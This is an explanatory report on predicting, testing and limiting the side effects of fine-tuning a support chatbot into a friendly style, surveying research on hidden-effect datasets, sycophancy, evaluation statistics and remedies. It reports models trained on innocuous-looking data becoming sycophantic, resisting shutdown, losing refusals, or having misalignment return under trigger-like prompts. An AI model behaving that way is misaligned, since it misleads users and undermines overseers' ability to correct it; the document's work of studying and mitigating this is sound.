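The researchers tested the method on datasets that change a model's preferences even though the examples don't seem to mention the thing preferred. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to detect anything in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

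| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. For Reagan, the direction is right, but the prediction is far too small. The method also underestimated the preference for pandas in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where it predicted 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%. One reason may be that the model writes nonsense when α is too large, so the method can't reproduce a preference as strong as the one for Reagan.

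The method failed differently for New York, where it missed the 75-percentage-point drop caused by fine-tuning itself. Training on ordinary data without a hidden preference also made the model almost stop naming the city, with the rate falling to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the New York data raised the rate by only 2.6 percentage points.

Even the good predictions may be less accurate in practice. Wang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which value will work best.

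The method also overestimated an increase in unsafe replies. After training on harmless instructions and answers that didn't mention safety, Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 40.8% to 44.9%, while the method had predicted 52.1%. A developer relying on the prediction would still have been right to expect that harmless data could weaken safety.

### Asking another model to read the data

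A developer could also show the training data to a strong language model and ask it what will happen. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will significantly increase the failure. An increase counts only if it exceeds the change that harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model, so the test partly separates the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

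Leading models were poor forecasters. The researchers measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. The best of 17 leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45, worse than guessing.

Chen and colleagues got better results by dividing the task into parts. One model looks through the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another reads the report and scores how coherently the data push towards each failure. A logistic regression, which the researchers fitted to the results of earlier fine-tunes, then combines four numbers:

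log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₀ + w₁f + w₂c + w₃B + w₄m

Here p is the predicted probability of the failure, f is how often it appeared in earlier fine-tunes, and c is its coherence score. B is the highest coherence score for any failure, used as a measure of how broadly harmful the data are, and m is how often the original model already shows the failure. The weights w₀ to w₄ come from the earlier fine-tunes.

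This regression scored 0.80 at ranking cases from new datasets and from stronger models than those in its training. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well (0.79), but its probabilities were much less accurate. Their average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Only about 22% of the possible failures in the test occurred, so predicting a 22% chance every time would have given an error of about 0.172, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

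The regression relies much more on B than on c, which is a problem for a style-only fine-tune. B is a good predictor of how many failures will appear, which helps if a dataset is generally corrupting. But friendly answers might make a model more sycophantic while leaving the other 15 failures unchanged, and a measure of general harmfulness could easily miss that. The datasets in the test were either deliberately flawed to some degree or meant as harmless controls, and none was a rewrite for style.

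Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining conversations were less misaligned than models trained on the full dataset. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked just as well, so the choice of which conversations to remove may not have been the main reason for the improvement.

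### Thousands of datasets with unexpected effects

Testing a prediction method requires many datasets with known side effects, and researchers had collected only a few dozen. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) produced 6,575 more. The team, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, used an automated search for data that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways that people reading the data don't expect.

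The datasets cover eight behaviours, including acting distressed, resisting shutdown and replying as if it were the nineteenth century. Each has about 150 questions and answers. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. An LLM judge found this dataset as natural as real post-training data.

The search used a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the effects often appeared in other models too. When the researchers trained five more Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets produced their effect in all five. Effects that were harder to predict were somewhat less general. The effect appeared in all five models for 84% of the datasets where every LLM reader had predicted it, compared with 53% of the datasets where none had.

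To see whether people could predict the effects, the team gave 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who chose from the list of eight behaviours. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 participants. Many datasets turned out to cause more than one of the behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted any of them as a correct answer. The table also shows the stricter score, which accepts only the behaviour that the search had aimed for:

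| Who predicts | Any behaviour the data caused | Only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The first column overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol predicted side effects. About 67% of the datasets in the study caused resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer, without reading anything, would have been right slightly more often than the researchers were. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually gave this answer. It still did far better than the researchers on the stricter score.

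The resistance to shutdown may come partly from fine-tuning itself, whatever the data. Ye and colleagues suspect that their training made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. They compared each trained model with its original but not with a model trained on ordinary data of the same kind. Some of the 6,575 effects could therefore come more from training on 150 short answers of any sort than from what is special about the dataset.

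The effects are also often modest. Most of the datasets cause several behaviours, and some didn't reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again. All the data are synthetic and the tests cover only single replies. Because the search selected datasets for being hard to predict, the 63% doesn't measure how well people would do with an ordinary dataset. But participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and that it was on the list, which a developer wouldn't know.

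That advantage may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did well here but did no better than chance when Chen and colleagues asked it directly for forecasts. Choosing the most likely of eight behaviours is easier than deciding whether a given one will appear at all. The support company faces the harder question, because it needs to know whether its friendly answers will make the chatbot sycophantic, without knowing in advance that they will change anything.

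### Reading the data for a change of style

The company can still learn a lot from its file of answers. A careful reader, human or machine, can find rewrites that invent a warranty term, drop a refusal or agree with a customer who is wrong. If the company has the original answers to the same questions, it can also compare them with the rewrites to find changes it didn't ask for. These checks find faults in the content, which would cause trouble in any style.

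Training on flawless answers can still change a model in unwanted ways because of what the model learned earlier. For example, training on a rubber duck's voice brought out a hostility to friendships. A persona vector might not reveal such a link between a style and a trait, so training on friendly answers could make the company's model sycophantic even if the answers scored zero for sycophancy.

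The file also doesn't show how the company will train on it. The learning rate, number of passes and model size all affect how much the model changes, and how far a trait spreads depends on how thoroughly the model has learned it. A forecast from the text alone is the same for a light fine-tune and a heavy one. Wang and colleagues' method and the regression take the original model into account, but not the training settings.

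Predicting the side effects of a small style-only fine-tune doesn't save much time. In Wang and colleagues' panda experiment, the simulation took about 7 minutes on one graphics processor and the real training took 42. Prediction is most useful when training is very expensive or when the developer has dozens of candidate datasets to choose from. A company with a few thousand rewritten conversations can just train the model and test it.

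## Testing a style-only fine-tune and limiting its side effects

The support company has trained its friendly chatbot and must now decide whether to release it. To separate the effect of the friendliness from the effect of fine-tuning itself, the company needs three models besides the old and new chatbots.

### Five models and one set of questions

The same-data control is trained on the original answers, and the opposite-style control is trained on cold rewrites of them. All the training runs should use the same settings, and one model should write both the friendly and the cold rewrites, at about the same length. The last extra model needs no training because it is the original model with "be warm and friendly" in its prompt.

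Suppose the company asks all five about the warranty, in messages from sad customers who believe something false. The original gets 10% of the questions wrong, and the prompted original 13%. The error rate is 12% for the same-data control, 11% for the cold model and 18% for the friendly one. Each subtraction isolates something different:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
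| Same-data control − original | +2 | Fine-tuning on these conversations, whatever the style |
| Friendly − same-data control | +6 | The friendly rewrite, with anything else the rewriting model changed |
| Friendly − cold | +7 | Friendly against cold, when one model rewrote both |
| Prompted original − original | +3 | The instruction, without any change to the weights |
| Friendly − prompted original | +5 | What training does beyond the instruction |

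Here fine-tuning accounts for 2 of the 8 extra percentage points of error, and the friendly rewrite accounts for 6. If the cold model had also been wrong 18% of the time, the company should suspect the rewriting model, which may have garbled warranty terms in both versions. If the prompted original model had been wrong that often, the company should change the instruction first. Comparing against the cold model alone wouldn't be enough, because a cold style may itself improve accuracy.

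### What to ask

The accuracy questions need known answers, and the models should reply in free text. Each question can come in the four versions used in the Oxford test: plain, with expressed sadness, with a false belief, and with both.

Testing emotion with only sad messages is too narrow. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, happy sentences produced the lowest share of safe replies, or tied for it, in all six models. Placement also mattered. One Llama model's honesty score rose by 37 points when an emotional sentence came after the question, but by 12 when it came before. The company should therefore include messages from cheerful customers and vary whether the emotion comes before or after the question.

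To measure honesty, the company could adapt the MASK test by asking the model plainly whether the warranty covers water damage, then asking again with a prompt that tells it to close a sale. The company should count refusals separately, since they can raise the honesty score.

The useful measure of hedging is the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge minus the share of right answers that do. If the original model hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the gap is 30 points. If the friendly model hedges 20% and 5%, the gap is 15 points, and customers get half as much warning of wrong answers. If the friendly model dropped only the hedges on right answers, the gap would widen.

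Testing refusals requires both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. Some of the harmful requests should express praise or disappointment, because sycophancy training weakened refusals most under that kind of pressure.

These tests only cover changes that someone thought of, so they would not have found the goblins. To look for other changes, the company can collect replies from the friendly model and the same-data control to open-ended questions and ordinary customer messages, and have people compare them without knowing which model wrote which. Rarer behaviours take more replies to find. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 replies (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), while one that occurs in 0.1% needs about 3,000 replies for the same chance.

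### Checking the judge

An LLM judge will probably score most of these replies, and their friendliness may affect its scores. To test this, the company can take 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers and write a friendly and a cold version of each. A person should check that the two versions differ only in tone. A judge unaffected by tone would give both the same verdict.

Suppose it doesn't. The judge catches 95% of the errors in cold answers but 85% in friendly ones, and it wrongly marks down 2% of the correct cold answers and 6% of the correct friendly ones. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would then get different scores:

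cold: 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.3%

friendly: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 13.9%

The friendly model would seem 2.6 points worse, entirely because of the judge. With the rates from the matched answers, the company can undo the error:

true error rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the friendly model this gives (0.139 − 0.06) / (0.85 − 0.06) = 0.10. The correction is less accurate when the test answers differ from the model's real answers, so using a more accurate judge is better than relying on a large correction.

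The measure of friendliness also needs checking. Shi and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers to the same question, then tested whether automatic scorers agreed on which was more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human ratings on 80% of the pairs and GPT-4o on 78%. SocioT Warmth, which the Oxford team used to choose its checkpoints, matched them on 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Warmth and empathy differ, and human raters had confirmed that the Oxford models were warmer, but a company that relied on this score alone could pick the wrong checkpoint.

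Safety judges can also mistake very short answers for harmful ones. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and gave them 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered these requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe content, flagged many of these letters as unsafe. The harmfulness rate it measured for one Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%, probably in part because of this error. The researchers recommend always measuring whether the answers are coherent as well. This check is especially important for a company that trains a model to be extremely brief.

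The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B was safer than the original on one set of requests and less safe on another. Results also depend on the judge. The compliance rate from a judge that checked for refusals was higher than the harm rate from Llama Guard, since an answer can be safe without an explicit refusal. A friendly chatbot, for example, may decline by kindly changing the subject. For the smallest Llama, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. The company should therefore measure both refusal and harm, and decide before the test which benchmark it will base its conclusion on.

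### How many questions

The number of questions depends mostly on how small a change the company wants to detect. For two models that answer separate sets of questions, the standard approximation is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of questions per model, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Setting z_α to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 questions per model.

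Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because a question that both get right or both get wrong adds no noise to the comparison. Suppose that on 7% of the questions the original model is right and the friendly model is wrong, and on 2% the reverse is true. The error rate still rises by 5 points, but about 280 questions are enough to detect the rise.

Testing whether sadness makes the harm worse takes more data because it compares two differences. Suppose the control is wrong on 10% of plain questions and 12% of questions from sad customers, while the friendly model is wrong on 15% and 22%. Sadness then raises the friendly model's error rate by 5 points more than the control's. Without pairing, the company would need about 1,550 questions of each kind per model to detect that difference. With the 125 MASK questions that both warmth studies used, a test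 can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more when scores are near 50%.

A long list of tests creates a different problem. If nothing has changed and the company runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must reach 0.25%. That brings the overall chance of a false alarm back below 5%, but it takes more questions:

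| Rise in the error rate | Questions per model, one test | Questions per model, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 7,300 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 1,300 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 370 |

The company would need fewer questions if it named a few main tests in advance, such as how often the model makes errors when a customer is mistaken and how often it refuses harmful requests. With four main tests, it would need about 970 questions to detect the 5-point rise. It can still run the other tests, but should treat a surprising result from them as a reason to run a new test rather than as a finding.

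### Repeated runs and limits set in advance

Testing with more questions gives a more precise error rate for one trained model, but it doesn't show how much that rate would change if the company trained the model again. In a new run, the data is shuffled differently and LoRA starts from different random numbers, which can shift the results by several percentage points. Suppose five runs of the friendly model have error rates of 13%, 17%, 12%, 18% and 15%, and five runs of the control have 9%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%. The averages are 15% and 10%. But a company that trained each model once could have gotten 12% for both and found no difference, or gotten 18% and 8% and found twice the difference between the averages.

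Given the variation between runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 8 points. Five runs each of the friendly, cold and same-data models make 15 in total. If each run took 42 minutes on one graphics processor, as in the panda experiment, all 15 would take about ten and a half hours.

Repeated training runs test the training method, but customers will use one particular model, so the company also has to test the exact copy it plans to release. In most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, harmfulness rose in the first one or two passes through the data and fell in later ones, so testing an earlier or later copy could give misleading results.

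A test that finds no significant change doesn't show that a model is safe either. With 200 unpaired questions, a test would miss a real rise from 10% to 15% two times out of three. A better rule is to set the largest acceptable rise beforehand, say 3 points, and release the model only if the whole confidence interval is below it. The friendly model above would fail because its interval reaches 8 points. Writing the rule down early also makes it harder to explain away a bad result after users say they like the new chatbot, as OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

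### Remedies

If the friendly model fails, the company can change how it trains or stop training the style in. No published experiment seems to have tested any of the training remedies on friendly answers with all the controls above. The closest tests vary in how much they resemble a style-only fine-tune:

| Remedy | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Steering during training | Ordinary medical answers, with no change of style |
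| Inoculation prompting | Correct mathematics answers in Spanish and capital letters |
| Examples of disagreement | Friendly training, but with firm corrections rather than warm ones |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | Answers that always mention goblins |
| Training on good and bad answers together | Correct answers in mathematics and law, with no change of style |
| Leaving the style in the prompt | Warm prompts, directly |

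### Steering during training

Preventative steering is the method that Wang, Zou and Wu used to make their models less sycophantic. It adds a persona vector v for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards:

activations during training = ordinary activations + c · v

The number c sets the vector's strength.

Suppose activations had just two numbers, one for warmth and one for sycophancy, and training on the friendly answers would raise both by 1. If the vector is (0, 1) and c is 1, training only has to add the warmth, and removing the vector leaves a warm model that is no more sycophantic than before. But if the vector also contains some warmth, say (0.6, 0.8), and c is 1.25, it supplies 0.75 of the warmth along with all the sycophancy. Training then adds only 0.25 of the warmth, so removing the vector removes most of it. This is a real risk because datasets with high sycophancy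 scores also tend to contain cheerful words.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) measured how preventative steering affects a model's ability to learn 1,000 new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the facts from 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering returned hallucination to its original level, with accuracy at 79%. Steering the model after fine-tuning instead cut accuracy to 37%. When the training data was ordinary medical answers that didn't teach any bad trait, preventative steering pushed the sycophancy score to about zero and hardly changed the MMLU score. That result is encouraging for a style-only fine-tune, but nobody measured whether the model's tone changed.

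MMLU is also a poor measure of refusals. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic answers and measured safety at different steering strengths. At the highest strength, harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded against Llama 11.9% of the time, up from 8.2% without steering, while its compliance with unsafe requests from another fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The largest Qwen model's score did not change on one benchmark, improved from 67% to 61% on another, and worsened from 42% to 59% on a third (lower is safer). Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

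Steering against hallucination, or made-up content, had a much larger effect. It cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen, although the models still hallucinated in at least 70% of cases. The training data had weakened refusals, and much of the drop may just reverse that.

### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting also supplies the trait during training, but through an instruction in the prompt. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Suppose a training answer contains a Spanish word to which the model gives a probability of 1%. The loss on that word is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, and training pushes the weights hard towards Spanish. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might be 90% and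 the loss only 0.1, so training pushes the weights much less.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on style by training GPT-4.1 on correct mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals, it later answered in Spanish in ordinary letters. Asking for Spanish during training also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less, though this didn't happen in a Qwen model.

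The data for a friendly fine-tune may not show the unwanted trait. The closest evidence comes from training on answers that express unpopular tastes but contain nothing harmful. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced the resulting misalignment. In a related test with insecure code, similar-looking prompts that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

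The company would have to word the instruction carefully. In a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user proposes a correct answer and the assistant praises and confirms it. Most instructions that asked for praise reduced the praise but not the sycophancy, while most that treated the user as correct did reduce sycophancy, usually with slightly worse performance on the mathematics task. So an instruction to be friendly might remove the friendliness and leave the sycophancy. The company should instead use an instruction that treats the customer as correct, such as "The customer is right about the warranty".

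Small changes to the instruction's wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the behaviour in the model before training. In the sycophancy experiment, this strength correlated with how well the instruction worked at 0.57, so measuring it helps to discard weak candidates but doesn't identify the best one.

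A more serious drawback is that the trait may remain in the model and return under certain prompts. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that misalignment returned under prompts that negated the training instruction, copied its structure or shared its keywords. One such prompt was "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." If the same happens with sycophancy, a company that adds "The customer is not always right about the warranty" to its system prompt to prevent sycophancy could bring it back.

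Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a small LoRA adapter trained only on the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter, keep it attached while training a second one on the real data, and then discard the first. In three tests, the basic version left no new hidden cues. Across nine experiments, some with sycophancy or a poetic style as the unwanted trait, it suppressed the trait strongly but kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. The averages are too uncertain to show how much better it is overall.

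*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead tries to narrow the cues that bring out an unwanted trait. In one version, examples with the trait come with an instruction that depends on a password, and clean examples come with wrong passwords. The model can then learn that similar prompts shouldn't bring out the trait.

### Examples of warm disagreement

The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of friendly corrections. The Oxford researchers suggested this but didn't test it. Shi and colleagues tested something similar. Their smaller dataset has 703 examples (about 15%) aimed at sycophancy. In the adaptive version, GPT-4o answered these firmly, and the Llama model trained on that version resisted users' opinions more often than before training.

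In the warm version, GPT-4o answered the same prompts under the Oxford instructions for warmth, and Llama's resistance didn't change. This isn't a fair test of warm disagreement, because those instructions don't include correcting mistakes, and some of the warm answers may have agreed with the user. The company would need to check that each example meant to correct a customer is friendly and does correct the mistake. It should also include examples in which the customer is right. Most of the work is writing and checking the examples. A chatbot trained on them may also sound a little less agreeable, which the company can measure.

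### The training objective

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on the same subjects, including mathematics and law. It measured how often jailbreaks succeeded and how far the models endorsed narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic statements. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the methods hardly differed in safety. Endorsement of such statements became pronounced at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. The support company's 3,000 answers of 250 tokens each total 750,000 tokens, which is within that range.

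One of the methods, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines SFT with a comparison between a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻ to the same prompt x. In the paper's version, the loss is:

loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ · log [ p(y⁺ | x) / ( p(y⁺ | x) + p(y⁻ | x) ) ]

The number λ sets the weight of the comparison. If the two answers are equally probable, the comparison adds 0.69λ to the loss. If y⁺ is ten times as probable as y⁻, it adds 0.10λ. The company could use a friendly correction as y⁺ and a friendly agreement as y⁻, so that the two answers differ in agreement but not in tone.

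ORPO models showed no measurable rise in dark traits, while ordinary SFT models showed the largest rise. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3% of the time against a model trained with inoculation prompts. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the problems, while the inoculated model solved 73.5%. ORPO also had an advantage over SFT because the rejected answers in its training data included unsafe ones. On the three subjects other than mathematics, the six methods' average jailbreak rates across all amounts of training ranged only from 10.8% to 12.4%.

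Inoculation prompting didn't reduce the dark traits in this study, but the prompts asked for behaviours such as logical fallacies rather than the traits the test measured.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the original model also prevented the rise in dark traits. But in Riché and colleagues' comparison, a similar penalty performed worst of the established methods, even at its best-performing strength. The results are consistent because a penalty on change outside the training subject interferes little with improving at mathematics but holds back a trait that is meant to spread to other subjects, such as friendliness.

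Another option is to correct the weights after training. SafeLoRA compares the weight changes from fine-tuning with the difference between the chat model and its base model, and adjusts changes that point in other directions. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on Llama-8B, the safest setting cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered mathematics accuracy from 68% to 50%. A milder setting cut harmful answers to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. For Qwen-8B on science questions, the safest setting lowered accuracy by 10 points and slightly increased harm. None of these tests covered sycophancy.

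### Leaving the style in the prompt

The company may be able to get the style from a prompt instead of training it, and it can edit a prompt within minutes if something goes wrong. But a warm prompt has side effects too. As Shi and colleagues made the prompts for GPT-4o-mini warmer, its score in school mathematics fell step by step from 91.5% to 84.6%.

A prompt that put accuracy first kept GPT-4o-mini's trivia score at 73%, the same as with an unemotional prompt, and lowered its mathematics score by 3 points. But it hardly made the model warmer, raising its empathy rating from 3.67 to 3.79 out of 5. Another prompt asked for warmth only on emotional topics and told the model not to add it unnecessarily. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini was colder than with the unemotional one, even on questions about mental health.

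A 60-token instruction also adds 6 million tokens a day for a company that handles 100,000 messages a day, and its effect may fade in long conversations, as prompted characters do. To decide whether the prompt is worth these drawbacks, the company can compare the friendly model with the prompted original. If both are equally warm and the prompted original makes fewer mistakes, the company should keep the prompt.
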